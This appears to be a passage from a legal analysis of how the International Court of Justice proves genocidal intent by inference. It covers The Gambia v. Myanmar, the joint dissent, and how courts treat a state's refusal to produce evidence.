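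The standard of proof largely determines what an inference of intent must establish. On the balance of probabilities, an applicant would only have to show that genocidal intent was more likely than all other explanations combined. A judge who must be fully convinced also has to rule out every reasonable alternative, because any that remains leaves room for doubt. The "only reasonable inference" test therefore applies the highest standard to circumstantial evidence of intent.

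The definition of genocide, which is a separate issue from the standard of proof, mattered most to Croatia's claim. Croatia had argued that an intent to stop a group from functioning as a unit was enough. If the Court had accepted this, the permanent expulsion of Croats from their towns could have been evidence of genocide instead of an alternative explanation for the crimes. A lower standard of proof would have helped Croatia much less. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had found beyond reasonable doubt that the purpose was displacement, so an intent to destroy would have been hard to establish even as more likely than not.

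The rules on attribution had a similar effect for Bosnia. The choice between "effective" and "overall" control concerned what Bosnia had to prove, not how certain the judges had to be. The standard of proof probably mattered more to complicity, where the judges had to decide what the authorities in Belgrade knew during a few days in July. Four judges voted against the finding that Serbia was not complicit.

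### Is it the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt?

There are good reasons to think that the Court's requirement to be "fully convinced" amounts to proof beyond reasonable doubt. A judge who still has a reasonable doubt is not fully convinced. In 2015 the Court called its test for inferring intent identical in substance to the one in *Tolimir*, a criminal trial at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, where the prosecution had to meet that standard. The Court also relied heavily on the tribunal's final findings, which met the same standard, and gave no weight to rulings that required less proof.

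The Court has never said that the two standards are equal, however. Serbia proposed the words "no room for reasonable doubt", but the Court used different wording in its 2007 judgment. It cited the page of *Corfu Channel* about charges of exceptional gravity, not the next page, where the phrase about reasonable doubt appears. Its wording varies elsewhere in the judgment. Paragraph 373 requires intent to be "convincingly shown", which sounds less strict. On complicity, the Court wrote that Serbia's knowledge was not established "beyond any doubt", which is a stricter test than a criminal court would apply.

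These variations look more like loose drafting than separate standards. No finding in either judgment clearly depends on a difference between "fully convinced" and "beyond reasonable doubt", so it is reasonable to treat them as the same standard in practice. But that standard is harder for a state to meet before the ICJ than it was for a prosecutor at the ICTY, because the ICTY could require UN members to produce evidence, while the ICJ cannot force a respondent to hand over anything.

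### Can a respondent always offer another explanation?

The main criticism of the test is that a respondent can nearly always offer an alternative explanation for its conduct. People who commit mass killings usually want something besides the death of their victims, such as land, revenge or victory in a war. If any such aim is a reasonable alternative, hardly any pattern of conduct will prove genocide. Under the test, a state may even benefit from admitting to other atrocities. Serbia argued that the attacks on Croats were meant to force them out, which is itself a serious crime. This argument carried little risk because the Court had jurisdiction only over violations of the Genocide Convention.

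In 2007 the Court distinguished the intent to destroy a group from the perpetrator's other reasons or motives. A government that exterminates a people to take its land still intends to destroy them, and its greed is no defence. Another aim therefore helps a respondent only if it reasonably explains the conduct without an intent to destroy. The aim of displacing people explained the conduct in Croatia, where the forces let most people leave, but not at Srebrenica, where forces took the men away to be shot.

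Defenders of the test reply that a finding of genocide must not rest on a guess about intent, because intent separates genocide from persecution and other crimes against humanity, which can involve the same killings and the same hatred of the victims. The ICTY's appeal judges made a similar point about Srebrenica, writing that the strict requirements "guard against a danger that convictions for this crime will be imposed lightly".

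The argument for such strict proof was made about a general who faced prison. It is weaker before the ICJ because a state cannot be imprisoned, though a finding of genocide still does lasting damage to a country's reputation and may expose it to large compensation claims. The argument is strongest where the evidence supports two accounts about equally well, and much weaker where the rival account comes only from the respondent's lawyers and leaves many of the killings unexplained.

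## Finding genocide by inference: The Gambia v. Myanmar

In 2015 the Court rejected Croatia's genocide claim because forced displacement was a reasonable explanation for the crimes against Croats. In 2026 it considered a similar explanation for what Myanmar's security forces had done to the Rohingya in 2017, but inferred, by nine votes to six, an intent to destroy.

The Gambia, a small Muslim-majority country in West Africa, brought the case in 2019. In January 2020 the Court unanimously ordered provisional measures, which are binding interim orders (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, 2026). It heard the merits six years later, and eleven other states intervened.

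### What the parties agreed on

At the January 2026 hearings, both sides accepted that The Gambia had to meet a heightened standard of proof, and that the "only reasonable inference" test applied to proving intent from a pattern of conduct. Deen-Racsmány (2026), in *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"*, notes that both also accepted the dominant reading of the Convention, under which genocidal intent means aiming at a group's physical or biological destruction.

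This meant The Gambia did not have to argue, as Croatia had without success, that stopping a group from functioning as a unit is enough for genocide. But it also meant that the plentiful evidence of mass expulsion could not win the case by itself.

The parties disagreed about whether the heightened standard was the same as the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, which suited Myanmar better as the accused state. The Court dealt with the standard of proof in a single paragraph (para. 80), where it again required "fully conclusive" evidence, although Judge Charlesworth had called for a different standard. It also held that the necessary certainty depends on how serious the allegation is.

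The international lawyer Marko Milanovic doubts that the label given to the standard of proof matters. In the second part of *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), he writes that the Court had avoided the words "beyond a reasonable doubt" in the earlier genocide cases because they belong to criminal trials, but that the standard it applied was in practice indistinguishable from the criminal one.

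### The evidence of the clearance operations

Myanmar said it had been fighting terrorism. The Court accepted that an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), had attacked police and army posts. Myanmar's forces then carried out what they called "clearance operations" in northern Rakhine State, where many Rohingya lived.

According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the Court found the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 dead. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh in 2017, and the operations wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages. *The Court Finally Said the Word* (Amos, 2026) lists among the findings mass executions of men and boys, widespread rape, extreme violence against children and attacks on people fleeing. The forces also burned bodies and razed the sites of the killings.

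The Court studied the villages of Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu most closely. These villages had also featured prominently at the hearings, as IIMM's *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (2026) describes. The Court examined seven more places in less detail and then considered what the operations had in common.

Ten places are a small share of some 392 damaged villages, and an applicant will naturally choose the ones with the most damning evidence. That evidence can prove what soldiers did there, but showing that the forces behaved similarly elsewhere requires broader evidence. This was one reason the reports of two UN bodies mattered so much.

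### UN investigators in place of a criminal tribunal

In the Bosnian and Croatian cases, the Court could use the findings of a criminal tribunal that had heard both prosecution and defence. No comparable set of judgments existed for Myanmar, so the Court relied mainly on the UN's Fact-Finding Mission and on the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which collects evidence for criminal trials. The Court discussed at length how much weight such third-party reports deserve (paras. 97–120).

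The Fact-Finding Mission had applied only a "reasonable grounds to believe" standard. Milanovic reports that this made the Court cautious about the Mission's findings, but that the Court considered its methods rigorous and found it more credible on the whole than similar sources in earlier cases. The Court gave the Mechanism's reports "considerable weight" (para. 119) because the Mechanism had collected evidence with proof beyond reasonable doubt in mind.

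Milanovic finds none of this very novel. But there is some tension with the 2007 judgment, which gave no weight to the Yugoslav tribunal's decisions to confirm charges, partly because the judges who made them had looked only for reasonable grounds. The Mission used much the same threshold. The best reason for treating its findings differently is that the Mission investigated for itself and explained its methods, whereas a judge who confirms charges reviews a prosecutor's file.

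A finding on reasonable grounds cannot become conclusive just because the Court repeats it. Suppose investigators find reasonable grounds to conclude that soldiers shot captured men in a village. The judges can compare the survivors' accounts with satellite images, testimony in court and the work of a second body. If these agree, the judges may be fully convinced of what the investigators reported more tentatively. But agreement between two UN bodies counts for less if they spoke to the same survivors. The Court made the same point in *Nicaragua* about newspapers that share one source.

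The Mechanism's work also differs from a tribunal's judgment. Investigators may collect evidence carefully enough for a criminal trial, but until the trial takes place, no defence lawyer has questioned the witnesses and no judge has ruled on the charges. The Court had once valued evidence that experienced judges had tested by cross-examination. Only a few witnesses faced questions in The Hague, so most of the evidence against Myanmar had not been tested this way.

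This weakness did not decide the case. In an earlier EJIL: Talk! post, *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), Milanovic explains that the dissenters would have reached the same result even if everything the UN bodies had assembled were fully proven. They disagreed with the majority mainly about what the facts showed about the army's intent.

### The factors behind the inference

Like The Gambia, which used a list of "indicators", the International Court of Justice worked from a list of factors, which it arranged in the four groups below (paras. 390–437). The last column is this report's assessment, not the Court's, of what each group can help to rule out.

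| Group of factors | What it includes | Explanation that it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| General context | Discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations, forcible displacement | That the forces were concerned only with insurgents and had no hostility to the Rohingya as a group |
| Selective targeting | The choice of Rohingya villages and victims; the burning of villages and resettlement of the land with other communities | That the Rohingya were accidental victims of the fighting |
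| Acts that violate the foundations of the group | Sexual violence, the targeting of children | That the forces were pursuing fighters; to a lesser extent, that they only wanted people to leave |
| Systematic nature and scale | Similar conduct in many places, and its extent | That undisciplined units acted on their own |

A fact helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Discriminatory laws are about as likely in a country that means to expel a minority as in one that means to destroy it. They are good evidence against the idea that the army had no interest in the Rohingya as such, but even a large amount of such evidence does little to show whether the army meant to destroy the group or expel it.

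Evidence that Rohingya land was resettled has the same limitation. Giving a village to new inhabitants suggests that the authorities did not expect the old ones to return. The old inhabitants might be dead, or they might be in Bangladesh with the border closed to them.

The violence against people bears more directly on the choice. An army that only wants to empty a village does not have to execute the men or attack the children, and it has least reason to attack people already fleeing to the border. This evidence still leaves some room for argument, because soldiers may use extreme cruelty to frighten a whole region into leaving. The Court had accepted in the Croatian case that killings could serve that purpose.

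The burning of bodies is harder to interpret. It suggests that the forces knew they had something to hide, much as Albania's silence about the mines suggested that Albania did in *Corfu Channel*. But soldiers who murdered villagers without intending to destroy the Rohingya would also have had good reason to hide the bodies.

The Court gave more space to the scale of the conduct than to any other factor (paras. 427–437). On deaths alone, Myanmar is closer to Croatia than to Srebrenica. Ten thousand people are about 1.4 per cent of those who died or fled to Bangladesh, and a smaller share of all the Rohingya in Myanmar. The earlier figures were about 0.7 per cent for Croatia and a fifth for Srebrenica.

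Death tolls are an incomplete measure of genocide, though, because the Convention also covers serious bodily or mental harm and conditions of life calculated to destroy a group. The Gambia relied on both. Perpetrators may also intend more destruction than they achieve, and hundreds of thousands of Rohingya survived by escaping. The killing of only a small share of the group therefore does not disprove genocidal intent, but the inference then lacks one of the facts that made it so strong at Srebrenica.

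### The only reasonable inference, but not the only intent

The Court clarified the test in paragraphs 438 to 443. Genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the pattern of conduct, but it does not have to be the perpetrators' only intent. An army may want to drive out part of a people and destroy another part, as Bosnian Serb forces did when they put the women of Srebrenica on buses and shot the men.

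Confusing the two requirements, which sound alike, can change the outcome. Suppose a judge assigns a rough likelihood to each of three possible accounts of an army's aims. The figures are invented to show the logic.

| What the army intended | Likelihood | Is this genocidal intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Only to drive the group out | 15% | No |
| To drive out some members and destroy the others | 65% | Yes |
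| Only to destroy the group | 20% | Yes |

This judge thinks it 80 per cent likely that the army wanted to expel people (the sum of the first two rows) and 85 per cent likely that it intended to destroy at least part of the group (the sum of the last two). Both figures can be high because the army has both aims in the middle row. Proving that the army wanted to expel people therefore does not refute the charge of genocide.

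The applicant would still lose, because the first row leaves a 15 per cent chance that the army had no intent to destroy, and a judge with that much doubt is not fully convinced. If the law required genocide to be the *only* intent, just the last row would count, and almost any evidence of another aim would defeat the claim.

Milanovic, in the first part of the later EJIL: Talk! analysis, calls this the Court's most important clarification of the test. Scholars had generally read the test this way already, but Milanovic is astonished at how much confusion there had been. The distinction also fits the 2007 judgment, which separated the intent to destroy from a perpetrator's other motives.

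Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, points out that all the judges agreed on this distinction but disagreed about which inferences the evidence permitted. He argues that courts should test each rival explanation by asking first whether the evidence supports it, and then whether it excludes genocidal intent.

The second step prevents a respondent from defeating the claim simply by naming another purpose. But two aims can be compatible without the army having had both. If the army could have wanted to expel the group with or without destroying it, the applicant still needs evidence of intent to destroy.

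### Why the Court rejected the counter-insurgency explanation

Myanmar's main explanation was that its forces were fighting ARSA. This explanation had some support, since the attacks on the police and army posts were real. But the Court considered much of what the forces did "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations" (para. 453).

This part of the decision is fairly easy to accept on the facts. Milanovic notes that Myanmar's forces already had most of their victims in their power, so these people did not die in attacks on military targets. An army shelling a rebel position might kill villagers by mistake, but raping women and executing captured men can hardly be accidental.

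The Court also clarified that a killing can be one of the Convention's acts of genocide without violating the law of armed conflict, although whether the forces obeyed that law may still be evidence of their intent (paras. 296–305). This made little difference in Myanmar's case because so few of the killings could plausibly have been lawful attacks. It could matter much more where most victims die in the fighting itself, as Milanovic observes of Gaza.

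After rejecting Myanmar's explanation, the judges still had to consider whether there was any other reasonable account, including accounts that would make Myanmar guilty of other grave crimes. After examining the alternatives (paras. 444–468), the majority said it was "fully convinced" that the forces had acted with intent to destroy a substantial part of Myanmar's Rohingya population.

### The joint dissent

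Vice-President Sebutinde, Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Nolte, and Judge ad hoc Kress, Myanmar's appointee for the case, signed a joint dissenting opinion. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they considered forced displacement and collective punishment each a reasonable explanation for the conduct (dissent, paras. 1, 2 and 94). Collective punishment here means making a whole community suffer for what some of its members did.

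The dissenters could accept either explanation without believing Myanmar's account of a campaign against terrorists. Since one reasonable alternative defeats the claim, they also did not have to decide which of the two was right or find either more likely than genocide.

The evidence more strongly supports displacement. Most Rohingya in the area fled, the forces destroyed their homes, and the authorities gave former Rohingya land to others. The Court's majority treated forcible displacement as part of the context from which it inferred genocidal intent, while the minority treated it as an alternative to genocide. Earlier cases support both uses. Forced removal supported the inference of genocidal intent at Srebrenica, where the killings already indicated such intent, and defeated that inference in the Croatia case.

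The displacement theory does not easily explain the violence against Rohingya who were leaving. A campaign to push them into Bangladesh does not obviously require attacking them on the way, and in Croatia, Serb forces had let most people leave. Collective punishment can explain this violence, as it had at Vukovar, and it fits the timing, since the operations followed ARSA's attacks.

But punishment is a weaker alternative than expulsion at Klamberg's second step. Expulsion is a different result from destruction, whereas punishment is a motive that does not limit how far the harm will go. An army that decides to punish a people by exterminating it intends genocide. Punishment therefore excludes genocidal intent only if the army meant to stop short of destroying the Rohingya. Most of the group survived, which is consistent with that explanation, but most of them also escaped, which could account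 for their survival.

The majority therefore had a good answer to each explanation taken alone. A combination is harder to rule out, in which commanders wanted the Rohingya gone and soldiers took revenge on them as they left. That would explain both the empty villages and the attacks on people fleeing, without an intent to destroy the group. The evidence that soldiers behaved alike in many places counts against this account, because uncontrolled revenge should vary more between units.

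### The votes and the claims that failed

The Gambia did not win on everything. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* gives the votes on the main findings.

| Question in 2026 | Answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Did Myanmar commit genocide? | Yes | 9–6 |
| Did it fail in its duty to prevent genocide? | Yes | 9–6 |
| Did it directly and publicly incite private persons to commit genocide? | No | 14–1 |
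| Did it fail to punish those responsible? | Yes | 11–4 |
| Did it fail to pass the laws that the Convention requires? | Yes | 14–1 |

The Gambia alleged four of the Convention's five kinds of genocidal act. The Court held that The Gambia had not conclusively proved one of these acts, measures intended to prevent births within the group (para. 372). The evidence the Court examined on this claim included Myanmar's restrictions on Rohingya marriages, births and birth certificates.

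The claim of incitement failed even though the Court counted anti-Rohingya hate speech among the factors that pointed to genocidal intent. The Court had considered statements by the armed forces and their commander, Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, and a network of military accounts on Facebook. These findings are consistent because incitement under the Convention must be direct and public, and hateful speech can reveal what an army thinks of a people without openly calling on anyone to destroy them.

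These failures are some evidence that the majority did not accept the rest of the case without scrutiny. They also mattered less than they seem to, because a state found to have committed genocide by killing gains little from being cleared of one other kind of act.

Nine judges voted for the finding of genocide and eleven for the finding of failure to punish, so at least two of the six dissenters on genocide must have joined the majority on the second finding. They may have thought that strong suspicion is enough to require an investigation, even if the evidence does not prove genocide. The Court ordered Myanmar to investigate suspects and, where warranted, prosecute them, and gave it two years to report on restitution and compensation. Myanmar's presidential spokeswoman called the ruling unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026).

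### Did the Court loosen its standard?

The dissenters accused the majority of keeping the old rules in name while undermining them in practice. In Milanovic's paraphrase, the majority's fidelity to the Bosnian and Croatian cases was at times "skin-deep". The majority had interpreted the idea of destruction somewhat more flexibly and, above all, had been more flexible about evidence.

Milanovic tests this charge by distinguishing a real change from an ordinary clarification. A change must depart substantially from a position the Court has already taken and could affect who wins. By this test, he finds that the Court did not adopt a new definition of genocidal intent, though there was "a bit of interpretative loosening", or a new standard of proof or test for inference. But he finds that the Court was substantially more flexible than before in its overall assessment of the evidence, so the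 dissenters' criticism is partly valid as a description. He considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole, but does not say he would have decided the case the same way.

Other commentators describe the result differently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *With Genocide Ruling, Justice Finally Descends Upon Myanmar and the Rohingya* (2026) credits the Court with "novel interpretations" of the Convention. Keitner (2026), in *Parsing the ICJ's Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar*, writes that the Court clarified the legal and evidentiary standards. The disagreement partly depends on whether one looks at the rules or at how the judges applied them, since a court can reach considerably different results under the same test.

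Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, are more critical, arguing that the Court's approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that this will not necessarily strengthen the protection the Convention gives. Their concern has some force, because listed factors such as discrimination, hate speech, selective attacks and burned villages would be expected in almost any campaign of ethnic cleansing. If those factors were enough to establish genocide, requiring an intent to destroy would do very little to distinguish it from ethnic cleansing.

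The majority's conclusion can be defended against this objection if it rested mainly on the executions, the rapes and the attacks on children and people in flight, and the other factors served to rule out innocent explanations. That would also distinguish the case from Croatia v. Serbia without changing the standard. The death tolls are harder for the majority to distinguish. In 2015 the victims' small share of the targeted group counted against Croatia's claim, but a share that may not have been much larger did not prevent the finding against Myanmar. Milanovic thinks reasonable people can disagree about whether the majority's approach would have changed the outcome of the earlier cases.

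Some of the difference may come from the sources available to the Court. The Yugoslav tribunal had already found that the common purpose in Croatia was displacement, and the Court had an obvious incentive to remain consistent with that finding. No criminal court had settled the purpose of the operations in Myanmar's case, so the judges had to infer it themselves from the investigators' material. The Court could therefore appear more flexible even if its approach to evidence was the same, because it had more left to decide.

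The nine-to-six split does not invalidate the finding, although it seems odd to hold that no other reasonable explanation remains when six experienced judges consider one reasonable. The Court decides by majority, and each judge has to apply the test personally. The Yugoslav tribunal could also convict by majority, even though it required proof beyond reasonable doubt, and five judges had disagreed when the Court found "no room for reasonable doubt" in *Corfu Channel*. The split does show how much such a finding depends on what each judge is willing to call reasonable.

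The judgment is therefore a less secure guide to future cases than its wording suggests. The dissenters included judges who had sat in the Bosnian and Croatian cases. Without the two judges ad hoc, the vote was eight to five, and the result would have changed if two of the eight had voted the other way. Milanovic expects the disagreement to affect the pending genocide cases, including the litigation over Gaza, and the Court's membership will keep changing before it decides them.

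## When a state withholds the evidence

A state accused of acting unlawfully in secret often holds the best evidence of what it did, and the Court cannot force the state to hand it over. Myanmar, for example, never let the UN investigators work on its territory, although their reports strongly influenced the outcome of the case against it.

Suppose, in the example of the customs post, that B's army kept a log of where its soldiers were that night and B refuses to produce it. The judges could let A rely more heavily on indirect evidence, such as the closed road and the military fuel. They could draw an adverse inference, concluding from the refusal that the log would have hurt B's case. Or they could reverse the burden of proof and require B to show that its soldiers were elsewhere. If the judges remained undecided, B would lose only if they had reversed the burden.

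### The British orders and the empty American chair

If a party refuses the Court's request for documents under Article 49 of the Statute, the Court must take formal note of the refusal, but the Statute provides no penalty and does not specify what the judges may infer.

In *Corfu Channel*, Albania argued that a British squadron had come in October 1946 to intimidate it and spy on its coast, which would have made the squadron's passage unlawful. The Court asked Britain for the squadron's orders, known by the code XCU, but Britain's agent pleaded naval secrecy and the British witnesses would not answer questions about them. One witness, the commander of *Volage*, did say that the orders described positions from which Albania had fired on British ships.

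The Court recorded Britain's refusal but would not draw from it any conclusion that differed from those supported by the ships' conduct. The ships had sailed in line, with their guns in the normal peacetime position. The Court added that knowing where the Albanian guns were did not mean that the ships had orders to reconnoitre them. The refusal therefore did not harm Britain's case, and the Court held that the passage was lawful.

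This is hard to reconcile with the Court's treatment of Albania, whose silence about the minefield counted against it in the same judgment. The two silences differed, since every navy keeps its orders secret, whereas a government that finds an unknown minefield off its coast has an obvious reason to complain. But the orders would have been much better evidence of whether the ships were also there to gather intelligence. The position of the guns was poor evidence of this, because a ship can gather intelligence with its guns at rest.

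Article 53 covers a state that does not appear. Albania stayed away from the last stage of *Corfu Channel*, when the Court fixed the compensation. The Court held that it did not have to verify every detail of an unopposed claim, but it still had two Dutch experts check the British figures. They valued the lost destroyer *Saumarez* at £716,780, but the Court awarded only the £700,087 that Britain had claimed.

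The United States withdrew from the *Nicaragua* case in January 1985, after losing on jurisdiction. The Court held that it still needed the "same degree of certainty as in any other case" that Nicaragua's claim was sound in law, and convincing evidence of the facts as far as the nature of the case allowed. It also held that an absent state must not profit from its absence. The judges tried to consider the American side fairly without its help, and took account of a State Department paper on Nicaragua's support for foreign rebels that the United States had never filed with the Court.

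Even with the United States absent from court, Nicaragua failed to prove some of its most serious allegations, including that the United States had created the contras and controlled them closely enough to be responsible for their crimes. The absence probably hurt the United States most on self-defence, because it had raised that defence and then sent nobody to court to present the evidence for it.

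### Serbia's blacked-out minutes

In Bosnia's genocide case, Serbia produced minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, the body that directed the Yugoslav army, with passages blacked out. Bosnia hoped the missing passages would show how far Belgrade had controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. In December 2005 it asked the Court to use Article 49 to obtain the full text, and it later repeated the request.

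Serbia replied that the passages were military secrets and concerned its national security. The Court declined to ask for them, observing that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence, especially from the Yugoslav tribunal's records. Bosnia then argued that Serbia's refusal should reverse the burden of proof, above all on whether the killers' acts were attributable to Serbia. The Court did not reverse the burden, and wrote only that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that the Court might draw its own conclusions.

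The Court drew no apparent conclusion in its judgment from the withholding of the documents. It had never called for them, so it also had no refusal to record under Article 49.

Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh of Jordan, one of the two judges who voted to hold Serbia responsible for committing genocide, attacked this part of the judgment in his dissent. He thought the full minutes could reasonably have been expected to clarify intent and attribution, the two questions on which Bosnia's main claim failed. In his view, the Court's reasons for not asking for them were even worse than its failure to ask. He argued that the Court, having noted Bosnia's suggestion, should have either shifted the burden of proof or given Bosnia the greater freedom to rely on inference that it had given Britain in 1949.

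Al-Khasawneh is right that the Court's main reason was weak. The judges could not learn what the redacted passages contained from Bosnia's other documents, however many it had. Serbia had also already given fuller versions to the Yugoslav tribunal for the trial of Slobodan Milošević, under an order that kept parts of them confidential, so disclosure to judges was evidently possible.

An adverse inference might not have changed the result. The refusal might have supported a general conclusion, such as that Serbia funded and supplied the Bosnian Serb army more than it admitted. But Bosnia needed to prove something more specific, that Serbia had directed the massacre at Srebrenica or had known in time that the killers meant to destroy the group. A judge could suspect that the minutes were damaging without knowing whether they covered the few days in July 1995 that mattered. The actual text might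 have mattered a great deal for complicity, where the vote was closer, but this is a better argument for obtaining the text than for inferring what it said.

### What the Congo could have documented

Three years later the Court came closer to shifting the burden of proof, in a case with much lower stakes. Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman, had lived in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for 32 years when the authorities arrested him in November 1995 and expelled him the following January. Guinea complained, among other things, that nobody had told Diallo of his right to have its consulate informed of his arrest.

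In *Diallo*, Guinea could hardly prove that Congolese officials had never told Diallo of his right, so the Court looked to the Congo for documents. It held that how far it relaxes the burden of proof depends on the subject of the dispute and the type of fact. Late in the proceedings, the Congo claimed that officials had told Diallo orally, but it offered no evidence, and the Court found a violation.

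The judgment limits this rule in two ways. First, a missing record does not always show that officials neglected a duty, because some duties do not normally produce paperwork and records can be lost over time. Second, the Court did not extend the rule to everything that happened in detention. Guinea alleged that Diallo had been mistreated and had received death threats there, but it lost on both points for lack of proof, even though the Congo controlled the place where he was held.

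The Court said that neither side alone bore the burden of proof, and that it would evaluate all the evidence both had produced. It did not call this approach a reversal of the burden, but the effect on the consular claim was much the same. Guinea won that claim because the Congo produced no evidence against it.

The Court reversed the burden more openly in 2022, when it fixed the compensation that Uganda owed the Congo. Uganda had occupied Ituri, a district in the north-east, so it had been obliged to protect the people there. The Court held that Uganda had to prove that its failure to protect them had not caused a particular injury in Ituri. But the Court had already found Uganda in breach of that duty in 2005. The reversal concerned the consequences of a wrong that the Congo had proved, so it is no precedent for making a state disprove the wrong itself.

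### Myanmar's refusal to co-operate

Myanmar appeared before the Court and defended itself, so Article 53 did not apply. The difficulty was that Myanmar had kept investigators out and then criticised what they produced.

At the start of the case, in December 2019, The Gambia asked the Court to order Myanmar to "grant access to, and cooperate with," all UN bodies investigating the alleged genocide (ICJ 2020, decision on provisional measures). The Court did not order this, but it did require Myanmar to preserve evidence and report on its compliance every six months (Impunity Watch, *Merits Hearings End in ICJ Genocide Case Between The Gambia and Myanmar*).

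By the January 2026 hearings, Myanmar had made the gaps in the evidence part of its defence. Adnan's *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* describes the exchange. Myanmar's counsel argued that a UN report has no special value just because the UN wrote it, and that its weight depends on its sources, its method, its quality and the access its authors had. They added that The Gambia had filed only a few witness statements from the UN's investigative mechanism, which in their view undermined the earlier reports. The Gambia replied that Myanmar was trying to disqualify the investigators' work by pointing to omissions that its own refusal had caused. It also called the army reports that Myanmar had chosen to produce "self-serving".

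Myanmar had a point about access, because investigators who cannot visit a village know less about it, no matter who kept them out. But the resulting gap in the evidence should not help Myanmar. A failure to find graves is evidence against a massacre if investigators searched the village freely, but not if soldiers kept them out. Adnan warns that accepting Myanmar's argument would reward obstruction, and wants the judges to weigh UN reports together with tested witnesses, satellite images, documents from the time and adverse inferences from the obstruction.

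According to The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* (2026), The Gambia's counsel also told the Court on 27 January that Myanmar's army had destroyed evidence to hide the scale of the killing. Counsel said some experts put the number of dead at more than twice the UN's estimate of 10,000.

Myanmar's refusal to co-operate did not stop the International Court of Justice from relying on the investigators Myanmar had kept out. The Court's final judgment deals with "Myanmar's non-co-operation" in paragraphs 128 to 131, at the end of its discussion of evidential weight and nearly fifty paragraphs after the one on the burden of proof. This placement suggests that the Court treated the refusal as one factor in weighing the evidence, not as a reason to shift the burden of proof to Myanmar. That would be consistent with its position in the earlier genocide cases.

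The judgment also examines Myanmar's compliance with the 2020 order separately from the question of genocide, and has its own passage on remedies for any breach. This makes an order to preserve evidence useful, because a state that destroys evidence after such an order commits a breach even if nobody can establish what the evidence would have proved. But the 2020 order came more than two years after the events of 2017, too late to protect much of the evidence on the ground.

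### How human rights courts treat silence

Human rights courts have gone further than the ICJ. From 1981 to 1984, between 100 and 150 people disappeared in Honduras. Witnesses typically saw armed men in civilian clothes take someone away, and the authorities then denied knowing anything. In 1988 and 1989 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided the first cases, brought by the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. They concerned a student, Manfredo Velásquez, and a teacher, Saúl Godínez.

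The Commission argued that a policy of disappearances is designed to destroy the evidence of each disappearance, so ordinary proof is impossible. The judges agreed to a two-step approach. The Commission first had to prove that Honduras carried out or tolerated a practice of disappearances, and then had to link the missing person to that practice, which it could do by circumstantial evidence and logical inference. The judges required proof convincing enough for so serious a charge, but did not apply the standard used in criminal trials.

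They also held that a state cannot defend itself by saying that the complainant lacks evidence that nobody can obtain without the state's help. Silence or "elusive or ambiguous answers" may count as acknowledging that the allegations are true, unless other evidence indicates otherwise. Honduras was responsible for both disappearances.

In a third case, the Commission failed to link the disappearances to the state. Francisco Fairén Garbi and Yolanda Solís Corrales, two Costa Ricans, vanished in December 1981 while travelling through Central America. The same practice of disappearances existed in Honduras, and the judges criticized the government for doing so little to investigate. But the evidence conflicted on whether the two had left Honduras for Guatemala, and in March 1989 the court held that it did not prove Honduras responsible. A government's silence could strengthen the Commission's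 evidence of such a link, but could not replace it.

The European Court of Human Rights has a rule for events that lie wholly or largely within the "exclusive knowledge" of the authorities. If someone is healthy when the police arrest him and dies in custody, strong presumptions arise against the state, and the burden may be regarded as resting on the authorities to give a convincing explanation. The court applied this rule to Turkey in *Salman* (2000), about a taxi driver who died after a night in police custody. The court officially requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it accepts that such proof may come from strong and consistent inferences or from presumptions that the state has failed to rebut.

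In *Al Nashiri v. Poland* (2014), the same court considered a Guantánamo Bay prisoner's complaint that the CIA had earlier held and tortured him at a secret site in Poland. Poland would neither confirm nor deny this and did not provide the documents the judges requested, even though the judges had offered to keep them confidential. The judges reconstructed the events from flight records, international inquiries, declassified American documents and expert testimony. They drew inferences from Poland's conduct, found the main facts proved beyond reasonable doubt, and held that the refusal to provide the documents had itself breached Poland's duty under the European Convention to assist the court.

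These precedents do not automatically apply to disputes between governments. A prisoner's family lacks the satellites and intelligence services a government may have, and a state that detains someone must account for him. The European Convention also obliges its parties to help the European Court establish the facts, whereas the ICJ's Statute only provides for taking note of a refusal. However, The Gambia could not dig up a field in Rakhine, just as a prisoner's family could not search a police station.

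### What the ICJ has accepted

| Response to missing evidence | Effect | Position of the ICJ |
|---|---|---|
| Admit more indirect evidence | The applicant can prove its case from surrounding facts, to the same standard | Accepted in *Corfu Channel* |
| Draw an adverse inference | The refusal itself counts as evidence against the state | Not drawn from Britain's refusal in 1949; left open in *Bosnia v. Serbia* |
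| Reverse the burden of proof | The respondent loses if the judges remain unsure | Rejected for Albania's knowledge of the mines and in the genocide cases; something close to it accepted in *Diallo*, and an actual reversal for injuries in Ituri |

The Court has been most willing to help an applicant when the respondent should have had an ordinary administrative record. It has been least willing when the missing papers were military secrets, which is probably when applicants need help most.

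### Should secrecy cost more?

The first argument for going further is that if a refusal has no consequences, a guilty government will hand over only what helps it. The problem grows with the gravity of the charge, because the Court then demands the strongest proof and the respondent has the strongest reason to hide it. Governments can also plan ahead to conceal evidence by issuing orders orally, classifying minutes and closing a region to foreigners. A rule that ignores such behaviour favours the governments that are best at it. Judge Schwebel made a similar complaint that the rule on admissions favours secretive states.

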